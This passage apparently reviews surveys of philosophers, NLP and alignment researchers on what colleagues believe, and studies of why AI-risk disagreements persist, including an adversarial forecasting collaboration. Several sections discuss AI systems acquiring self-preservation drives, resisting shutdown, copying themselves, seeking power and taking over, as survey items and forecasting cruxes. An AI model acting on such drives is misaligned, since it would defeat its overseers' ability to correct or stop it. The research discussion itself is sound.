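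The nearest precedent is the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022 and asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) about the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction, so participants could earn money in other ways. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* mentions rewards for persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller disasters and correct predictions of other people's guesses.

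The last of these is reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends for topics that are hard to score objectively. It rewards forecasters for predicting the group's opinion, errors included, which gives them a reason to think carefully even when the outcome won't be known in time. But it doesn't reward forecasters for having good grounds to disagree with the group. The surprisingly popular rule is meant to identify such forecasters.

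### Facts and values

All these methods for finding the right answer assume that a fact influences the votes. More people would say that Philadelphia is the capital if it were, because more of them would have learned it at school. It is much less clear what fact would influence votes on whether compassion should be one of the traits alignment promotes. Two researchers can have the same evidence about what compassionate AI systems would do and still vote differently because one cares more about animals. Surprisingly high support for compassion would show that people had underestimated their colleagues' support for it, but not that alignment should promote it.

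Prelec and colleagues go further and suggest that panels could use the rule to judge artistic merit. Their tests don't support this, because participants estimated the market price of artworks, which anyone can look up. A philosopher who believes in moral facts could reply that people perceive them imperfectly, much as they half remember state capitals, and that a well-informed minority might see them more clearly. That may be true, but nobody has a list of correct moral answers to test the rule against.

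Many disputed statements in alignment combine a factual question with a value judgement. Whether the next dollar should go to s-risk or x-risk work depends on how much each kind of work would achieve and on how bad astronomical suffering is compared with extinction. An organiser could poll the first part as a factual question, such as whether $10 million would produce a method that reduces the chance of such suffering. For the second part, the organiser can only report how many respondents hold each view and how many people they think share it.

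## Do researchers misjudge what their colleagues believe?

Survey organisers have asked philosophers, NLP researchers and alignment researchers for their own views and for predictions of their colleagues' views. All three groups made large errors on some subjects. The philosophers' and NLP researchers' errors are fairly well measured, but the alignment researchers' errors are harder to measure because of how they were asked about their colleagues.

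### Philosophers in 2009

Later metasurveys follow the model in Bourget and Chalmers's *What do philosophers believe?* (2014). In November 2009 they invited the 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments to answer 30 questions, such as whether God exists and whether the mind is purely physical. About 47% did. Straight after the survey closed, they ran a metasurvey that asked philosophers to predict the survey's results. For each question, respondents divided 100% among the listed positions and a remainder for answers such as "undecided" and "the question is too unclear".

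Only 216 members of the target group made predictions, which took much more effort than voting. Bourget and Chalmers say in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that they considered a prize for the most accurate predictor but decided against it because it might have encouraged people with no idea to guess.

Respondents greatly underestimated how many colleagues would fall into the remainder. Bourget and Chalmers attributed this to mistaken ideas about how people answer surveys, so they dropped the remainder and rescaled the other percentages to total 100. Even then, the typical prediction was off by 14.8 percentage points. On a question with two sides, an error of about that size could mean predicting an even split when the actual split was 65 to 35.

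| Position | Average prediction | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 67.7% | 45.7% |
| Some statements are true by meaning alone (the analytic-synthetic distinction) | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| Scientific realism | 67.0% | 86.6% |
| Moral realism | 52.9% | 67.0% |
| Empiricism, as opposed to rationalism | 66.5% | 55.7% |
| Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory | 60.0% | 59.6% |

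On four of the 30 questions, the philosophers collectively named the wrong view as the most popular. On three more they expected a close result where there was a large majority, and on 16 they picked the right majority but underestimated it. Their average was within 1.2 points of the actual figure on five questions, but this overstates how accurate they were individually. On Newcomb's problem, individual predictions missed by 15.7 points, but some were too high and others too low, so the average was almost perfect.

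Misjudging what colleagues believe can weaken a researcher's work. In Bourget and Chalmers's example, a philosopher leaves the analytic-synthetic distinction out of an article it would strengthen because she wrongly thinks most of her colleagues reject it.

Some of these errors could come from people who had no idea and guessed 50%. If about half of the respondents did this and the rest were accurate on average, the average prediction for scientific realism would be 67%, compared with actual support of 86.6% (own calculation). Guessing can't explain the errors about aesthetic value, where the average prediction was on the wrong side of 50%, or about empiricism, where it was further from 50% than actual support. Philosophers also overestimated support for nominalism, which denies that abstract objects such as numbers exist, and underestimated support for moral realism and for knowledge that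 doesn't depend on experience. Many of them apparently thought their profession was more hard-headed than it was.

The philosophers underestimated the popularity of their own views by an average of 2.5 points. This doesn't rule out the false consensus effect, because the average error doesn't compare estimates of the same view by people who hold it and people who reject it. The Stanford students' predictions about term papers showed that people can underestimate how common their own view is and still show the effect.

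Philosophers who held views whose support the field underestimated, such as moral realism and the analytic-synthetic distinction, tended to predict more accurately overall. A false consensus effect would help produce this result, since people who assume that others share their views would have given higher, and so more accurate, estimates for the underestimated views they held. Younger philosophers also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.29 with year of birth).

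### NLP researchers in 2022

Michael and colleagues put 32 statements to NLP researchers in May and June 2022. They chose topics on which people in the field often seemed to think they were in the minority, or to assume that others agreed with them, and tested the wording on about 26 people. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no midpoint. The researchers told anyone with even a slight preference to choose a side, so "depends, leaning negative" counted as weak disagreement. People who couldn't judge could say that they knew too little, that the question was ill-posed or that they preferred not to answer. On every statement, fewer than 20% of respondents used these options.

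This scale avoids a middle answer that means several things. It also counts people who are nearly undecided as supporters or opponents, so a 60% majority may include few firm believers.

The table compares actual agreement with the average prediction. The last column, calculated for this report with the guessing formula from the previous section, shows what share of respondents would have had to guess to produce that average prediction if their guesses averaged 50% and everyone else predicted correctly. The paper's text and charts differ by one to six points on four values, one of which is in the table. The table uses the charts because they fit the gaps described in the paper's appendix.

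| Statement, in brief | Predicted | Actual | Guessers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% | 91% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% | 61% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% | 91% |
| The main ethical problems can be solved with better data and accuracy | 47% | 25% | 88% |
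| NLP research has had a good effect on the world | 73% | 89% | 41% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% | 25% |
| Recent linguistics or cognitive science will inspire one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 | 42% | 61% | Impossible |
| Some important problems will require built-in assumptions designed by experts | 37% | 51% | Impossible |

The largest error concerned the statement that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve practically any important problem, given the computing power and data that could exist this century. Respondents expected the field to be split on this statement, but five in six of those who took a side disagreed with it. Guessing may explain part of the gap, but if it were the only cause, about 91% of respondents would have had no idea what their colleagues thought about one of the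 most discussed questions in the field, which is hard to believe.

Random guessing is an even worse explanation for the result on other disciplines. If 91% of respondents had picked one of the five ranges at random and the rest had answered correctly, about 27% would have chosen the correct range of 80–100% (own calculation), but only 11% did. Respondents might still have chosen the middle range because it felt safe, which would pull the average towards 50% without spreading the answers across the ranges.

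Neither kind of guessing explains the result for the statement on linguistics and cognitive science. On average, respondents predicted that 42% would agree, but a clear majority did. Chance is also unlikely to explain why the average prediction was 8 points below 50%, since the margin of error for 327 people would be only about 4 points (own calculation) even if the predictions were as widely spread as the five ranges allow. Some of these researchers must have believed that most of their colleagues would not agree with the statement.

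Respondents made a different kind of mistake about built-in assumptions. They expected most of the field to oppose such assumptions, but it was evenly divided. A researcher who proposed them in 2022 might have expected most of her audience to disagree, when half agreed with her.

The average prediction was almost exactly right on AGI and on whether a model trained only on text could understand language (49% predicted, 51% actual). Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers know these subjects are controversial. But people who knew nothing about their colleagues' views would also have produced an average near 50%. An accurate average prediction about a divided field is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, unless the individual predictions cluster around the middle and respondents are confident in them. On government regulation, for example, the average prediction of 35% was close to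 the actual 41%, but 31% of respondents had expected agreement of 20% or less.

### Other explanations for the NLP results

Respondents predicted the views of all active NLP authors, but Michael and colleagues compared the predictions with the answers of a sample that was 73% academic. That difference could explain some of the apparent errors. For instance, 82% of the academics thought that private firms have too much influence, compared with 58% of respondents from industry. The average prediction was 61%, which would be right if the field had about seven industry researchers for every academic (own calculation). Such a mix is unlikely, since academics publish a great deal of NLP research, but a less extreme one would still reduce the error. A different mix can't remove the error on the question about other disciplines, because even among industry respondents 68% agreed, well above the predicted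 53%.

Differences between groups of respondents can also affect how closely predictions match the results. Among women, 65% thought that explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems, compared with 42% of men. The average prediction was 38%, much closer to the men's answers. Most researchers in the field are men, so people may judge the majority view mainly from men's opinions. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought that language models could understand language, compared with only 31% in Europe. The prediction on this question closely matched the overall agreement of 51%, but it might have been less accurate for a sample with fewer Americans, who were more likely to agree.

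Wording is another possible cause. Michael and colleagues argue that vague terms should affect votes and predictions equally, so the gap between them is still meaningful. That holds only if people read a statement the same way when predicting as when voting. A respondent voting on the scaling statement may notice the words "practically any" and "existing techniques", and disagree. When predicting, she may think of colleagues who are enthusiastic about large models, and forget that many of them would also reject such an extreme claim. She would then misjudge their answers to this statement despite knowing their general attitude.

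Respondents may also have pictured only firm supporters when asked how many people would agree at least weakly. That could explain why they underestimated agreement on benchmarks and other disciplines, but not why they overestimated it on scaling and on solving ethical problems with better data.

Public debate probably contributed to these misjudgments. Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers heard more from enthusiasts for scale than the number of enthusiasts justified. They also found that 67% of respondents considered most published NLP research to be of dubious scientific value, while respondents had predicted 48%, and suggest that critics may keep quiet. But respondents also underestimated how many of their colleagues thought NLP had done good, predicting 73% when the figure was 89%, and silence among critics can't explain that. A general tendency to predict percentages too close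 to 50% would fit both results.

Michael and colleagues also asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most popular answer, chosen by 33%, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, but only 12% of respondents ranked it first when predicting the field's answer. Another 20% ranked "other" first, although only 3% chose it. Michael and colleagues assumed that these respondents had entered their rankings upside down, so they reversed them, which made little difference to the main results.

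A researcher might also misjudge colleagues by assuming that people who share one opinion share others. Opinions on different subjects were only moderately related. The strongest correlation between sections of the survey was 0.43, between thinking that private firms have too much influence and thinking that the field focuses too much on scale. The component that best separated respondents, roughly enthusiasm for large models, explained 11.7% of the variation in answers and personal characteristics, so a researcher who knows that a colleague is enthusiastic about scale can infer rather little about the colleague's other opinions.

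### Alignment researchers in 2024

In an earlier exercise in 2021, Rob Bensinger invited readers interested in alignment to guess the mean and median answers of his 44 survey respondents, in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. One reader reported in a comment on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* that their guesses were substantially too low, though they correctly expected MIRI staff to give far higher answers than everyone else. One person's guesses don't show how well people in the field knew each other's views.

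AE Studio also surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024, who rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each statement appeared first as "I think X" and later as "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes X".

Respondents were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues considered promising. They correctly expected evaluations and interpretability to rank highest, ahead of practical methods such as adjusting a model's training to remove deception. Plans to have AI solve alignment ranked lower, and theoretical work ranked last.

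They did worse on several broader questions:

- **Timelines:** most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought the community did.
- **Capabilities:** they generally rejected the statement that researchers should not do alignment work which might also advance capabilities, but expected the community to be more opposed to such work.
- **Optimism:** they were more hopeful than they expected colleagues to be about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.
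- **Intelligence:** they overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how often colleagues would name high intelligence as the quality that most makes a person effective.

Respondents were hopeful, though they generally thought current research was not on track to solve alignment. These views conflict less than they seem to, since someone can expect significant progress and still think it will fall short. AE Studio still found the result encouraging, and a researcher who had been discouraged mainly by her colleagues' supposed pessimism could reasonably agree.

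A similar pattern appeared in a parallel survey of about 250 people active in effective altruism. They rated the promise of work on AI risk at 3.84 out of 5 on average, but predicted an average of 4.43. The predicted priorities were closer to large funders' spending than the actual priorities were. People may have inferred their community's opinions from its budgets, which reflect the judgement of a few funders.

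### A measure that can find errors where there are none

AE Studio compared the spread of individual answers with the spread of answers about "the community as a whole". The two can differ even when researchers know exactly what their colleagues believe. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers expect AGI within five years, and everyone knows this. All 100 should then disagree that the community as a whole expects AGI so soon. The first chart would show 30% agreement, and the second would show none.

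This problem could explain the whole result on whether alignment should be more multidisciplinary. More than 55% of respondents agreed that it should, but they gave more lukewarm answers about what the community believes. Those answers are sensible if slightly more than half of the community agrees, since a well-informed respondent could hardly have said that the community as a whole strongly believed it.

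The result on timelines is more convincing, because respondents' own views and their guesses about the community leaned in opposite directions. Respondents who knew that most colleagues did not expect AGI within five years should have denied that the community expected it. Some may have taken "the community as a whole" to mean its best-known members, whose forecasts could have been shorter. Others may have said that the community expects AGI soon because many members take the possibility seriously, even if few think it likely. A real misperception still seems the more plausible explanation, but the survey can't measure its size in percentage points.

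This flaw matters less for the finding that respondents accurately predicted their colleagues' research priorities. If people know that colleagues prefer interpretability to theory, their answers will usually reflect it whether they describe an average, a majority or a typical colleague. Respondents also had good evidence about priorities, because researchers can see which projects others join and publish, but they can't see one another's private forecasts about AGI.

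The organisers acknowledged that respondents could interpret the prediction question in different ways, and suggested asking them in future to predict the full distribution of answers. Asking what percentage of a named group would agree, as Michael and colleagues did, would be simpler and remove most of the ambiguity.

### Was the sample the alignment community?

AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. One commenter doubted that the sample matched what people imagine when they hear "alignment researcher". The commenter had started the survey but given up, finding it long and not wanting to answer some of the compulsory questions, many of which were about personality. They argued that busier people would be more likely to give up, so the sample probably contained many junior researchers and leaders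 of small or informal organisations. Some people might also have been put off because an unfamiliar for-profit company was running the survey.

The organisers replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for over a year. They also listed organisations that respondents had named, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. The survey took about 15 minutes, so the donation was worth $160 an hour, which they considered enough to attract busy people who would have given to charity anyway.

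The reply shows that most respondents were doing alignment work, but it doesn't fully answer the commenter. A single respondent was enough to put an organisation on the list, which also includes several training programmes. Neither DeepMind nor MIRI appears on it, though some respondents didn't name an employer. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. According to AE Studio, 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. That is about 22 people (own calculation), almost as many as there are organisations on the list, which suggests that some of the organisations were very small.

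The sample affects how accurate the predictions appear, as well as the votes. Suppose most respondents were newcomers who took "the alignment community" to mean senior researchers at large organisations. Their predictions could have been right about those researchers and still have seemed wrong, because AE Studio compared them with the answers of other newcomers. An organiser could check this by surveying a separate group of senior staff and comparing the newcomers' predictions with that group's answers.

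### What has probably changed

The NLP survey closed five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the paper appeared in 2023, Michael and colleagues already wondered how far opinions had moved, and pointed to claims that GPT-4 was a step towards AGI. In 2022, 57% of respondents considered recent work on large models a significant step towards AGI. That majority would very probably be larger now, and fewer researchers would doubt that a language model can understand language in some sense. Concern about catastrophes may also have spread since 2022, when 36% of NLP researchers thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a disaster as bad as nuclear war this century. Field found broad concern among AI experts in 2025, but the statement in that survey was much milder, so the result doesn't establish a trend.

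It is less clear how opinion on scaling has changed. Larger models have achieved a great deal, but their developers have also introduced new training methods, so a researcher can be impressed by the results and still deny that existing techniques were enough. If actual agreement has risen from 17% towards the 47% that respondents predicted, the gap will have narrowed even if researchers are no better at judging their colleagues. Opinions on ethics or on learning from other disciplines depend less on what the newest models can do, so they have probably changed less.

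The statement about linguistics and cognitive science is due to be settled in 2030. Since 61% agreed and respondents expected only 42% to, the surprisingly popular rule would select "yes". The vote surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems of the time used little from the previous 50 years of research in those fields. If that is also true of the most-cited systems in 2030, both the majority and the rule will have been wrong.

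AE Studio's result on timelines has aged simply because the five-year window has moved. "Within five years" meant by 2029 in 2024, but it means by 2031 in 2026, so more people could agree without having changed their forecasts. The median forecast at the February 2026 summit was 2033, which suggests that a typical attendee still would not have expected AGI within five years. However, leaders at a meeting are only a rough guide to researchers recruited online.

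Researchers' beliefs about their colleagues may have changed more than their forecasts have. More than 60% of AE Studio's respondents already supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development in 2024. Employees of AI companies asked for less than a pause in their July 2026 letter, but someone who thought in 2024 that hardly anyone inside the companies had such worries now has reason to think otherwise.

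In the two 2025 surveys on digital minds, AI experts underestimated the probabilities their colleagues gave in Caviola and Saad's survey and overestimated them in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. These errors don't show a consistent tendency to overestimate how much colleagues expect from AI.

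## Why do researchers disagree when they understand each other?

Two researchers can read a question the same way, know what their colleagues think, and still give very different answers. One of them may not know the arguments. Or they may expect different things to happen in the next few years, have different ideas about how the world usually works, or want different things.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If sceptics don't know the arguments, reading and discussion should bring the two sides closer. If the sides expect different near-term events, their estimates should converge when both assume the same events have happened. If their background views differ, they will still disagree under that assumption, and probably about subjects other than AI. If their values differ, each side could accept all of the other's factual estimates without changing its position.

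### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety.

| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
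| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Some specialist machine learning terms were also unfamiliar to many respondents. About four in ten had never heard of Markov random fields, a standard type of statistical model, or had heard only the name.

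Respondents also rated nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a controllable tool: future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and catastrophic risks are overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent: advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

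The clusters are sets of correlated statements, and one person can accept parts of both. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, but 78% (77% in the detailed results) thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements (own calculation).

Respondents who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

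The evidence that familiarity with safety concepts makes researchers take the risks more seriously is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worried people may also be more likely to read about safety. And a few specialists could produce the whole correlation. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. If those seven averaged 3.5 on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4 and everyone else averaged 1.1, the seven would create a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion (own calculation).

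Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence about cause. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. However, the reading took less than five minutes. Only 87 people continued after the reading, about 22 for each text, so only a fairly large effect would have shown up.

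Conversation may persuade researchers more than a short text does. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. Gates presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the second said the same of it.

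Those who rejected the argument about intentions often said that:

- the normal course of AI development will solve alignment problems
- developers will test systems and catch the faults before release
- perfect alignment isn't necessary
- humans have alignment problems too, so AI's may be no worse

The interviewees' main objections to the argument about shutdown were that designers wouldn't choose an objective that gives an AI system an incentive to avoid being shut down, or that people or other AI systems would monitor it. Seventeen interviewees were more concerned about misuse, and 11 thought that humanity faces greater dangers than AI.

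Someone who expects testing to catch the faults has understood the argument but disagrees about what developers will do. Prior knowledge made only a modest difference. About 41% of respondents had heard of AI alignment, and just under two thirds of them accepted the argument about intentions, compared with about half of those who had never heard of alignment (own calculations).

Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. But the question didn't measure which way their beliefs had moved. A lasting effect was less common among people who had accepted the argument about intentions (45%) than among the rest (60%, own calculation). Some may have become more worried and others found better reasons not to worry.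 Both Field's readers and Gates's interviewees had only brief contact with the other side, so these studies can't show what sustained discussion would do.

### How to measure a crux

If discussion doesn't settle a dispute, the two sides can look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's position. DeepMind's alignment team described its cruxes in words. An organiser can also measure a crux by asking each person for three probabilities: that the answer will be yes, that a catastrophe will happen if it is yes, and that one will happen if it is no.

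Suppose the question is whether, by 2030, evaluators will find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Concerned researcher | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe today | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Probability that the answer is yes | 50% | 10% | |
| Probability of catastrophe if yes | 28% | 5.5% | 22.5 points |
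| Probability of catastrophe if no | 12% | 0.5% | 11.5 points |

Each person's two conditional estimates, weighted by the probability they give each answer, must average to their current estimate. For the sceptic, 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The concerned researcher's estimate will move by 8 points either way. The sceptic's will move by 4.5 points after a yes and by 0.5 after a no, so the expected movement is 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.9 points. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call a person's expected change of belief the value of information.

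Another measure, the value of discrimination, is the expected change in the gap between two people's forecasts once a question is answered. A simple version averages their probabilities of a yes, which gives 30% here. The gap would be 22.5 points after a yes and 11.5 after a no, so the expected gap is 0.3 × 22.5 + 0.7 × 11.5, or 14.8 points. That is 4.2 points less than today's gap, a reduction of about 22%.

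The gap shrinks in this example only because the two people predict different answers. If they assigned the same probability to a yes, the average of the two possible gaps would equal today's gap of 19 points, because neither person can expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. So two people who make the same near-term predictions can't expect events to bring them closer in percentage points, however much they learn from those events.

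Whether a yes answer would narrow the disagreement also depends on how it is measured. The gap between the two estimates would widen from 19 percentage points to 22.5, but the ratio of the concerned researcher's estimate to the sceptic's would fall from 20 to about five.

An event that would greatly change someone's estimate can be a poor crux if it is very unlikely. Suppose a certain disaster would raise the sceptic's estimate from 1% to 50%, but the sceptic gives it a one in a thousand chance of happening. The expected change in the estimate is only about 0.1 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags.

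### Eight weeks of debate

Rosenberg and colleagues ran their project for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to look together for evidence that would change their minds.

The 11 sceptics had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the Institute's 2022 tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

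The sceptics began by reading standard arguments for AI risk. Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side in which both had to summarise the other's views. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

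The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left billions of people alive would not count.

| Probability of catastrophe | Start, median | End, median | End, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

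The gap between the medians narrowed by about 5 points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited the response of governments and the public to AI, which became much stronger that spring after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something close to an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. The study had no comparison group that made forecasts without debating, so it is hard to say whether the discussion itself changed anyone's estimate much.

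People in other adversarial collaborations haven't always changed their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and about 41% that it was complicated. In the AI project, 15 of the 22 changed their estimates for reasons other than fixing a typo (own count), but four of those 15 were sceptics who moved further from the concerned group.

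Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues consider moderate evidence that poor understanding doesn't explain the dispute. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary. This point was that many things must go right for humanity to survive, some of them unlikely. The sceptics may have understood each of the concerned group's arguments without seeing which one mattered most to that group.

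### How much depends on the years to 2030?

The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

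Sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said a real demonstration of such abilities would change their estimates. Concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

Other questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. A result that resolves one group's doubts may therefore not change the other group's views. Progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them.

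The 5% figure makes the near-term questions look less important than they are. An event that raised the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, would close only about 1 point of a 20-point gap. Yet for at least half of each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic whose estimate is 1% and who gives a question a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would raise the estimate to 3.4%, and a no would lower it to 0.4%. Either answer would be informative for the sceptic but would barely change the gap with a concerned participant at 25%.

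The figure also covers only one question at a time. Several answers together could have a larger effect, but the Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask how the answers are related. If METR found that AI seeks power, AI would probably also be better at writing software, so participants shouldn't treat the results as independent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* contains the participants' conditional forecasts under aliases, so anyone can try other measures of the gap.

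One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Participants may defer to their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think they would more likely see such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. If so, a published poll could itself change opinions, and would do so more reliably if it described the field correctly.

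### How does the world usually change?

The two groups agreed about more distant events that might seem central to the dispute. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

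The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI will cause extinction, halve the human population or make people very unhappy over the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about speed. The groups also differed on the chance that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, with medians of 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group, so the dispute isn't only about whether a few people would survive.

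The two groups compared AI with different past events. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of more intelligent species such as humans, which often drove other species extinct, including large mammals on most continents. No amount of information about current AI models can settle which comparison is right.

The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, any of which can fail. If a catastrophe requires five developments, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.8⁵, or 33%. But if survival requires five developments with the same odds, the probability of catastrophe is 67%. A general distrust of long arguments therefore doesn't settle whether catastrophe or survival should get the lower estimate.

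Commenters on the Institute's summary debated whether the disagreement was really one of worldview. One suggested that people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can point to the past. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that if people with good forecasting records aren't persuaded by an argument, it is probably not strong enough. That is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on whether those people have forecast anything like AI. Most evidence on forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years.

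If a general difference in outlook explains disagreement about AI, it should also appear in other subjects. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did for every extinction risk, including nuclear weapons and disease. But the difference was much larger for AI, so general outlook probably explains only part of the disagreement about AI.

### What values can explain

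Values can't directly explain different answers to the Institute's main question, because whether AI causes a catastrophe is a matter of fact. But they may affect which evidence people look for or want to believe. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI sooner were less worried about its risks. They could want it sooner because they think the risks are small, or they could play down the risks because they want it sooner.

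Opinions about the moral status of AI didn't fit the division between tool and agent. In Field's survey, 57% of respondents agreed that some current or future AI systems may have a welfare people should care about, and this belief correlated little with the others. *Why They Disagree*, which analyses debates on a well-known podcast, attributes disagreement about x-risk mainly to different beliefs about cause and effect, not different moral values. The opposing camps in the debates shared the aims of making AI beneficial and avoiding catastrophe.

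People with different forecasts may also want the same policy. One sceptic saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high".

Values matter more when researchers choose between kinds of disaster. Suppose two people agree that spending $10 million on x-risk work would reduce the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, and that spending it on s-risk work would reduce the chance of astronomical suffering by one in 100,000. If one considers such suffering five times as bad as extinction and the other considers it 50 times as bad, the first will conclude that x-risk work does twice as much good, and the second that s-risk work does five times as much. They would vote differently on CaML's statement about the next dollar, and answering forecasting questions would not resolve their disagreement.

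An organiser could test whether a disagreement is about facts or values by asking each respondent to accept a colleague's factual estimates for the sake of argument and vote again. The dispute was about facts if the votes then agree, and at least partly about values if they still differ.

### Scoring the forecasts

Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions resolve in 2030, but some forecasts from similar groups have already resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel that the Institute started in 2025, made up of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Because the same people can answer again as events unfold, researchers can see who was right and who changed their mind.

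Panellists often forecast a range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. If a forecaster's ranges like this are well judged, about half of all outcomes should fall inside them.

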